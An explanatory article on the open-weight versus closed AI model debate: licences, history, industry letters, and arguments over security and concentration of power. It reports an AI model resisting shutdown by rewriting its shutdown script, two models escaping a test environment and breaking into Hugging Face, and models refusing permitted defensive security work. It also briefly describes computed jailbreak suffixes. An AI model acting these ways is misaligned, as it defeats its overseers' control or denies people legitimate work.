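# Open-weight and proprietary AI models: the debate over releasing weights and how it divides developers

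## What releasing a model's weights means, and how the dispute began

Some companies that train large AI models publish the finished model as a file that anyone can download. The best known of these open-weight models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other companies keep the file on their own machines and charge for access. These proprietary, or closed, models include Anthropic's Claude and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. Developers, researchers and officials have argued since 2019 over which approach is better, partly because of safety and money and, since 2025, also because of rivalry between the United States and China. OpenAI and Meta have each switched approaches more than once.

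### What the weights are

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns text into numbers, puts those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Whatever the model learns about grammar, chemistry or Python is stored in the weights. The program that runs them is short, and for many models it is public, but the weights are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing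 a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The number of weights in a model determines who can run it. Muse Glimmer, a small model that Meta announced in August 2026, has 30 billion, few enough for a PC with one consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, which would fill about 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, a common format. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model on two linked desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory, which requires shrinking each weight to roughly one byte. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and is impractical to run at home.

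Most people who use open-weight models of that size therefore rent them from a hosting company, much as they would rent a closed model. But any number of hosts can offer the same open weights. Seven companies were selling access to Muse Spark Open on its first day.

### What a download allows, and what the developer gives up

A customer usually builds on a closed model through an API, a paid interface that lets a program send text to a model running on someone else's machines and get text back. The provider decides everything else, including which version of the model runs and how long it stays on sale.

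A person who has a model's weights can read every one of them, along with the intermediate results the network computes on its way to an answer, while an API normally shows little beyond the answer. A researcher with the weights can therefore trace which parts of the network were active when it produced a falsehood or a refusal.

That person can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. A law firm might use a few thousand of its own contracts. One cheap method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter explainer from mid-2026, estimates that the job takes hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI does for GPT-5 according to Bengio and colleagues, but then the provider chooses the method,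 holds the data and can refuse the job.

A downloaded model runs without an internet connection, so patient records or source code can stay on the user's own computers. The developer also can't retire a copy that someone else has downloaded. By contrast, when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API the day before *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* appeared, every application that relied on them had to move to another model or stop working.

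A developer that releases a model's weights loses control of the model. The developer cannot see what people ask it to do, so it cannot spot an attack in progress or ban the account behind it. When someone finds a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas a closed provider can fix the model for all its customers at once. The developer also cannot take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete it, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

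Some safeguards also stay with the developer. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests keeps that training when its weights are released, although later fine-tuning can remove it. But filters that screen requests and answers run on the developer's servers, so downloaders don't receive them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The result covers one behaviour in one model, but a gap that large is a reason to test a model without its filters before releasing its weights.

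### Degrees of openness

Developers have several options between API access and a full release. These options differ in what the developer releases and in the licence.

| What the developer provides | What a user can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| App or API only | Send requests and receive answers | Claude |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model, by the provider's method | GPT-5 |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Download, run and modify, with limits on who may do so or for what purpose | Llama 4, Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open |
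| Weights under MIT or Apache 2.0 | Download, run, modify and resell for any purpose | DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 |
| Weights, training code and data | Also study and repeat the way the developer made the model | Olmo |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are short licences that programmers already used for ordinary software. They let anyone use, change and sell the work if they keep the original notices, and Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights. AI companies write most of the restrictive licences themselves. Meta's licence for Llama requires the largest technology companies to ask Meta for permission and forbids a list of uses.

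A licence does not change the weights file itself, so a restrictive licence constrains companies with something to lose but does little to stop criminals. It may not bind even those companies. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. If it does not, licences that rest on copyright have no legal basis.

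The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to calling every downloadable model "open source", as many people do. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. To make that possible, the developer must release the weights, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and either the training data or a description of it detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Accepting a description in place of the data was the most disputed part of the definition. The OSI allows it because developers cannot lawfully republish some of the data they train on.

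The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of how researchers use the extra material. Ai2, an American research institute, releases its Olmo models with the full training data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers added new information to the data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. With only the weights, they would have had the finished model but no record of what it was trained on.

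Hardly any prominent developer goes that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the OSI asks for. That requirement comes from the OSI's 2024 definition, not from the ten-point definition of open-source software that Mozilla prints beside the finding. Mozilla also chose the sixteen releases, and fully open models exist outside that selection. Olmo is one, and the report's introduction praises a Swiss consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Nvidia goes part of the way with its Nemotron models, releasing what *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) calls the vast majority of the data. Still, "open-weight" is the accurate term for the models that most people download.

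### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

Publishing weights used to be common. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, came with its weights, and so did OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018. In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 but withheld the largest, citing the risk of machine-written spam and abuse. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model in November. Researchers still use OpenAI's term for this approach, "staged release". With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through an API. RedMonk attributes the industry's shift to closed models at least as much to commercial motives as to caution, since a company can charge for what is scarce.

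Meta became the main supplier of open weights partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. In July Meta chose to release Llama 2's weights publicly and allowed commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained in an open letter released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 that Meta makes its money from advertising and had no API business to protect. He also argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, and that Meta should never have to build on a competitor's closed platform.

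DeepSeek moved the centre of open release to China. It published R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, and the model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Nvidia briefly lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value as investors wondered whether AI needed as many chips as they had assumed. State policy helped sustain such releases. According to RedMonk, China treats open-weight models as a way to lead in AI and subsidises their makers, partly through an $8 billion investment fund.

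Days after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history over openness. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models under the Apache 2.0 license that were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes as a test, and it reported that even those versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

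On 8 April 2026, Meta launched its first closed model, Muse Spark, across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, without releasing its weights or a technical paper. RedMonk quotes a description of the model as "not suitable for open sourcing". It suggests that some of these retreats from open release may be financial, because an open-weight model is expensive to train and often has no obvious way to recover that cost.

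On 27 July 2026 the start-up Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to that time, under a stricter licence than its predecessor, K2. Kimi K3 ranked third on the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The same month, White House officials floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, and Nvidia and more than 200 other companies signed an open letter against restrictions.

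### Who releases what in December 2026

Chinese companies publish the largest open-weight models, and they do it quickly. RedMonk puts the usual wait between a Chinese model's announcement and the release of its weights at 10 to 14 days, compared with 100 days or more for many American models. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba, which had kept earlier versions of its top model closed, launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week. The model's licence restricts commercial use, while a 27-billion-parameter model in the same family has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot made a similar choice with K3, so the largest Chinese models now tend to come with conditions that the smaller ones lack. In October, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, was the top open-weight model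 on Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to Brand and Lambert.

DeepSeek has continued to release models under the MIT licence, including V4.1 Flash in October, but on 3 December it published a policy that sets conditions on future releases. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes how the company compares each model with existing ones in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological hazards. DeepSeek can release the weights of a model that is weaker than the best open-weight rival. If the model matches or beats that rival, the company requires further analysis, protective measures and internal approval. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek keeps the weights private unless it can document a margin of safety. Because the company approves its online service separately, it could sell access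 to its strongest future model through the API without ever releasing the weights.

Meta had promised the weights of Muse Glimmer in August and had not delivered them by early September, but it changed course again on 15 October and published Muse Spark Open, with extra safety training because the weights would be public. The model comes under Meta's own licence, whose commercial terms let "many developers" use it for free, which implies that others must pay or cannot use it. An American company that wants a large domestic model on permissive terms can use Beam, which the start-up Reflection released under Apache 2.0. Nvidia, which sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, continues to release Nemotron.

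Google and OpenAI sell their strongest models and give away smaller ones. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes Gemma, which it trains on Gemini's outputs, under the Apache 2.0 license. OpenAI released a series of GPT-6 models in the autumn, all through ChatGPT or its API, while its two gpt-oss models remain free to download.

Anthropic does not release the weights of any Claude model. The company says its main reason is that powerful models without guardrails are dangerous, and it also depends on selling access to Claude. RedMonk sees a commercial incentive but still judges Anthropic's conviction about the danger to be deep.

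## The case for releasing weights

The best-known statement of the case is an open letter to American policymakers. Nvidia and 24 other organisations published the first version, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Shepard (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the signatories name neither Moonshot nor China.

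The signatories present open weights as the successor to the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose code now supports most of the internet. They ask the government to widen access to computing power for startups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a common technique that officials should not confuse with theft. The same week, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

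### Who signed, and what they sell

Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, were missing from the first list but joined over the following weekend, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, counted 77 names at about that point. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) put the number at 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft stopped adding names after more than 270. The final list also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic never signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he disputed that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers.

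Most of the signatories would make money from more open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that models run on, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers. Box, ServiceNow and Replit build applications on top of models, so their costs fall when models get cheaper, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in companies of that kind. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who helped build Olmo, says companies like to "commoditize their complements", meaning that they gain when the other products their customers need to use theirs become cheap. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, although Meta was keeping Muse Spark closed at the time.

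OpenAI and Google don't fit that pattern, but signing required little of them because the letter commits nobody to releasing anything. OpenAI later kept its whole GPT-6 series closed. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi complains that interests like these drive the debate, but accepts that there are good arguments for openness, including privacy, academic research and a wider variety of models.

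### Access, rivalry and control

The letter's signatories first argue that open weights let a startup, university or public body build on an advanced model without training one itself or paying the highest prices for every task. These organisations can then save the most capable models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else.

This argument assumes that most work doesn't need the best model available. AT&T's experience suggests that a good deal of it doesn't. Open models handle about 25% of the company's AI usage, and it expects the share to reach 80%, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. But AT&T is a large company with its own engineers, and the 80% figure is a forecast. Smaller organisations may struggle to put a downloaded model to use. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out that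 a model, unlike ordinary software, needs a lot of computing power, further training, and people to deploy and oversee it, and that few organisations can supply all of these. The signatories concede part of this when they ask the government to help with computing power.

The signatories' second argument is that open weights increase competition. Hosts that sell the same open model have to compete on price and speed, and the signatories expect the same pressure on makers of chips and applications. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' API usage, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), an article by an employee of Reflection, one of the signatories. But that concentration developed over three years in which companies could already download capable open models, so the figure is weak evidence that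 open weights reduce it. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open generative AI has not really disrupted the established oligopolies. This competition also depends on someone continuing to pay to train models that competitors may then sell.

Third, the signatories argue that open weights give customers control. A company that holds the weights can keep its data in-house, fine-tune the model, and change suppliers without losing its adaptations. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds a technical reason to run models locally. A request to a distant data centre can take tens of milliseconds, which is too long when a car or rescue drone has to steer, and the connection may fail.

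Closed models can also become unavailable for political reasons. *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), a Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI interview with its director, James Landay, reports that a Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A customer with its own copy of a model could have kept using it. But the customer could still lose the legal right to use that copy, as American companies would under a ban on Chinese models.

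Some licences weaken the control argument further. According to Lambert, the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require companies that sell access to the models to make a separate agreement with the developer once they pass $20 million in revenue. Most users of models this large rent them from such companies, so their freedom to change supplier depends partly on whether the developer will sign agreements with several hosts. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences don't require such agreements.

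### Concentration of power

Many supporters of open weights care more about who governs the technology than about prices. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power and treat AI as a public good, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. But Seger also co-wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which recommended that developers keep some future models closed, at least at first.

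Nobody elects AI companies, which answer mainly to their shareholders. If a few of them control the most capable models, they decide who gets access, at what price, and which values the models express to users. Brookings adds that such companies could also shape regulation to keep out new competitors. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, which signed the letter, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he objects that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may pursue.

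A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off people's access to it. Critics worry that nobody can recall a released model, but that is the main attraction for people who fear the developer or the government that regulates it.

*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a political dissident planning a protest with AI. If the dissident uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read the requests, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. Customers also usually need a payment card from a bank the provider trusts. Running a model on the dissident's own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents activists need. Renting a larger open model from a host would mean sending the requests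 to someone else's computer again.

Seger and colleagues separate four meanings of "democratising" AI: widening its use, its development, its profits and its governance. Open weights do most to widen development, because outside programmers can modify the model and learn from it. They also help more people use AI, provided that somebody builds an interface for those who can't program, and they leave more of the profit with users and rival developers. They do least for governance, because downloading a model gives someone no say in what its developer builds next or in the rules that apply to it.

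Releasing weights may even strengthen the developer. Programmers who learn their trade on a company's open model are easy for that company to hire, and it can copy their improvements into its own products. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, an analysis published in *Nature*, criticises claims about open AI for overlooking the concentration of the industry behind the models, including its control of computing power and data. The developer also decides whether to release later models. Anyone with a copy of Llama can still run it, but only Meta could decide in April 2026 to keep its successor closed. Open weights therefore protect people against losing a model they already have, but offer much less protection against falling behind when the developer stops publishing.

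The letter's signatories also argue that if much of the economy depends on a few closed models, each becomes a "single point of failure", and outsiders may not notice when one goes wrong. Having many models helps only if they don't all fail in the same way. According to the American Action Forum, Hugging Face hosts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some flaws in Qwen will have passed into many of them, so the number of independent open models is much smaller than the total.

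### Security and the open-source analogy

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* puts the burden of proof on regulators, who should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only when a risk is unacceptable and can't be addressed in a less burdensome way. That rule works well for products a company can recall, but regulators may get that proof after a model's weights are released, when a restriction can no longer remove the copies.

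Brookings goes further than the signatories' concession and argues that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. Anyone can examine an open model, while only the developer's employees can see the inner workings of a closed one. Brookings also argues that the safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. It then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and kept the sensitive records on its own machines.

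The incident is good evidence that an investigator may need a model without filters set by someone else. It is weaker evidence for openness in general, because a closed provider could relax its filters for security teams it has vetted. It also doesn't show how much the same models help attackers. Lambert, a prominent advocate of open models, reopened that question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical software vulnerabilities in October.

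The signatories base their claim that openness makes models safer on the history of software. Linux is the usual example. Thousands of programmers can read its code, so they find and repair its flaws faster than one company could.

A program's source code consists of instructions that people wrote. A reviewer may notice that a program copies a visitor's text into memory without checking its length, point to the line, and add the missing check. Other people can confirm that the repair works, and automatic updates then deliver it to most users. A model's weights are numbers, not instructions that someone wrote. If a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Zulu, someone has to ask it in Zulu to find out, because reading the weights won't reveal the problem.

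A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. The developer can't delete a faulty line of code and usually has to train the model further, which may make a bad answer rarer without ruling it out. Seger and colleagues say repair is difficult because researchers don't understand well how models work inside, some faults come from the training data, and a model can't reliably tell a malicious instruction hidden in a document from a genuine one.

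Even a good safety fix for a model may not spread. People install ordinary software updates because the updates protect them or improve the program, but a safety update to a model often removes an ability, and people who want that ability have a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues draw on a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which publication favours defenders when attackers would have found the flaw anyway and when defenders can easily fix it and distribute the fix. Ordinary software often meets those conditions, but Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that for increasingly capable AI models, publication would tend to favour attackers.

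Defenders of open weights have a good reply about finding flaws. A closed model's weights are just as unreadable, even to the company that owns them. Since everyone has to find flaws by experiment, it matters how many people can experiment and how freely. Software testers also find many bugs this way, by feeding a program strange inputs and seeing what breaks. Seger and colleagues agree that a large pool of outsiders is valuable for finding flaws. Users sometimes discover what a model can do many months after its release, and some behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, which an API may limit or forbid.

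One discovery supports both sides of the debate. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests when added to the end of a prompt. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Studying open models exposed a weakness in closed ones that their developers could then work on, but it also gave anyone with the open weights a method of attack.

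Outsiders can sometimes look for flaws without a public download. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 before release, and a developer can give selected researchers the weights privately. Brookings is therefore wrong to suggest that only employees ever examine closed models. But with private access, the developer chooses the examiners and decides what they may see. Seger and colleagues warn that companies may prefer researchers whose work suits them, and that even an honest researcher may not know what to ask for. When weights are public, researchers can study them without being chosen by the developer or having to request access. The software analogy thus supports letting many people search for flaws, but it gives little reason to hope that repairs will reach everyone who has a copy.

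### Why some supporters want more than weights

A programmer can study Linux by reading its source code, from which a computer builds the working program. The closest equivalent for a model is its training data, together with the code that processed the data and ran the training. The Open Source Initiative and Landay both welcome open weights but argue that they lack some of what made open-source software useful. In the Stanford HAI interview, Landay says that a model with public weights and secret origins is "not an open model" but "open distribution."

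The missing data matters most to anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour. A researcher who has only the weights can show that a model describes one ethnic group less favourably than another, and can find parts of the network involved. But the researcher can't tell whether the training text was slanted, whether it contained too little about that group, or whether the developer introduced the slant later. Landay says that outsiders therefore can't study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. They also can't check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training text. If they were, a high score may partly reflect memorised answers.

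Training code records how the developer cleaned the data, in what order the model saw it, and how strongly each example changed the weights. Without it, nobody else can repeat the training, or change one decision and observe the effect. Seger and colleagues give the example of researchers who were studying instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. These researchers did not compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not establish that this training was the only difference between the two. Both models were closed, but an open-weight model with undocumented training poses the same problem. Withholding the short program that runs a finished model matters much less, because a competent programmer can write a replacement.

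In the Open Source Initiative's terms, people who have a model's weights are free to use it but only partly free to study and modify it. They can adjust the finished model but can't rebuild it from better data. Landay adds that most of the major designs in modern AI, including the transformer network behind today's language models, came from published research that other people could question and extend. Those ideas spread through papers, so this history supports publishing methods, which a developer can withhold even if it releases the weights.

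Fuller release also has risks, since each extra component makes a model easier to reproduce and alter, for malicious users as well as researchers. Brookings also argues that many users who need weights would gain little from the rest, which is probably true of a company that only wants to fine-tune a model on its contracts. Landay bases his case on science and public trust, and he wants universities to build leading systems themselves and publish everything. Few universities could pay for that without outside money. The public computing power and shared datasets that the July signatories asked for would help, but no company promises in the letter to publish its own training data.

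## The case for keeping the most capable weights private

Anthropic and others who favour private weights apply their argument only to the most capable models. A capable enough model could help someone do great harm. A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for abuse, fix faults, ban users and withdraw the model, but it loses these powers if it publishes the weights. It can still publish a harmless model later after withholding it, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous one.

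### Why the two mistakes differ

The harms at issue are mainly cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned that AI could put both within reach of small groups. Few people who want to cause mass deaths have the expertise to do it, and a model could supply that expertise. His warning about cyberattacks has partly come true. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software on its own from start to finish.

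Anthropic's automated systems screen requests to its models for signs of hacking or weapons work, and the company can close the accounts responsible, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Anthropic could also choose who used Mythos Preview first. Fasano and colleagues, who write for Anthropic, report that these trusted security teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A closed model can also be taken offline quickly. The export-control order against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models kept them offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*.

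The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses both kinds of model, agrees that publishing weights removes these controls. Its *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) adds that a developer can't limit how heavily someone uses a model on their own hardware.

OpenAI acted on this reasoning in July 2025. ActuIA reported that Sam Altman postponed the company's open-weight model days before its planned launch to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month, so users waited a few extra weeks. If it had released the weights first and then found a serious problem, it could have warned people but could not have recalled the copies they had downloaded.

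Although a release can't be undone, a developer deciding whether to wait still has to weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against what people lose by going without the model. If tests have found little danger, or an equally capable model is already free to download, waiting deprives people of the model and prevents almost no harm. Waiting is most useful when a few more weeks would reveal a lot about the model, because the developer can still act on what it learns.

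Withholding weights can also do lasting damage. David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, wrote in August 2026 that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). If a few companies used years of exclusive access to entrench themselves, publishing their old weights afterwards might not undo their advantage. Kahn also cites a Financial Times report that the British government was assessing what it would cost to lose American models, partly because of the restrictions on Fable 5. The difference between wrongly releasing weights and wrongly withholding them is therefore clear for one model over a few months, but much less clear for a policy that lasts for decades.

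### What Amodei asked for

Critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

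Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Open weights have little to do with that danger, because such a government could train its best model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may make those dangers worse, but he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

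He asked for three measures instead:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake American models without them.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Training on American models' outputs lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
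- **Mandatory safety testing.** Developers should have to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

None of these measures would ban open weights, but the chip controls and the action on distillation would slow the Chinese companies that publish the largest open models. Amodei acknowledges part of this effect, writing that chip controls would hamper the training of models beyond the reach of American law. He wants test results to determine whether an open model is too risky, and he mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open weights safer.

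The testing proposal has a gap, because an American regulator can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too, but he doesn't say what should happen if it refuses.

Amodei agrees with much of the open letter that Nvidia organised. He accepts its points about access and customer control, grants that open weights increase competition "at least for some use cases", and agrees that governments should deal with distillation through targeted legal and commercial rules. But he disputes the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

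The word "necessarily" is Amodei's; Microsoft and the other signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, though they stated without qualification that open models broaden defensive capability. The two sides are closer on safeguards than Amodei suggests in his reply. They disagree more clearly about defence, where Amodei's main example is biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years. He wants testers to investigate this risk and does not claim that a model has already done it.

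### How much time private weights buy

Even OpenAI doesn't expect private weights to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation permanently. In its April 2026 cybersecurity plan, it wrote that AI with advanced cyber skills would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. It wanted democratic countries to use their temporary lead to build lasting defences. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough idea of how long that lead lasts.

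Six months is useful for software because a security team can find a flaw, fix it and send users the fix before a comparable open model appears. The 10,000 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's programme are good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws, but they don't show how many have been repaired. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, planned a much shorter wait of about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it.

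The same lead would help much less against a biological weapon if Amodei is right that defences take years. Keeping Claude private for all that time might not prevent an attack if another company published an equally dangerous model. For biology, the case for private weights therefore depends on nearly every capable developer withholding its weights, which explains why Amodei wants rules for all of them.

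Mishcon de Reya concludes that keeping weights closed may give defenders more time but won't change the long-term outcome. Restricting access hinders less capable attackers but does little against a state that can train its own model or steal one. The firm recommends building computer systems that stay secure even when attackers have the best tools, just as cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure when an attacker knows the algorithm. That is good advice for computer security, but people can't redesign their immune systems to resist biological attacks in the same way.

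Delay also hinders legitimate users. Mishcon de Reya says closed providers regularly refuse to help with authorised security tests, even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do some of this work. It would prefer tiered access, with more freedom for professionals who accept more accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer a version of this by requiring organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. How much private weights hinder defenders depends largely on how quickly such schemes admit the people who need them.

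### OpenAI's mixed position

OpenAI sells closed models but also gives away gpt-oss, and in the summer of 2026 it argued both sides of the debate. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying together in Washington in July for government reviews to cover competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and were raising alarms about Chinese open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* also described them as warning policymakers together. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for testing models quickly.

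OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, sounded more relaxed on 23 July. When reporters asked about a possible ban on Chinese models, he said that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). OpenAI signed the open letter a few days later. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape a separate petition for tools to slow AI development. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) called this combination an attempt to occupy both sides of the divide.

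In mid-August, Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that companies had released open-weight models whose cyber skills were only a few months behind the frontier. He expected the next one to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3. He wrote that OpenAI had been releasing its own cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders since earlier in the year. The post recommends OpenAI's security products, though Brockman adds that competitors' tools would also work.

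These positions are consistent if OpenAI considers weaker models safe to publish and the strongest ones too dangerous. It released gpt-oss after its tests found no high-risk capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. But the letter does not distinguish between weaker and stronger models, and Axios noted in July that OpenAI had not explained how openness within a national framework would work. It is therefore hard to predict whether OpenAI would publish a more capable successor to gpt-oss.

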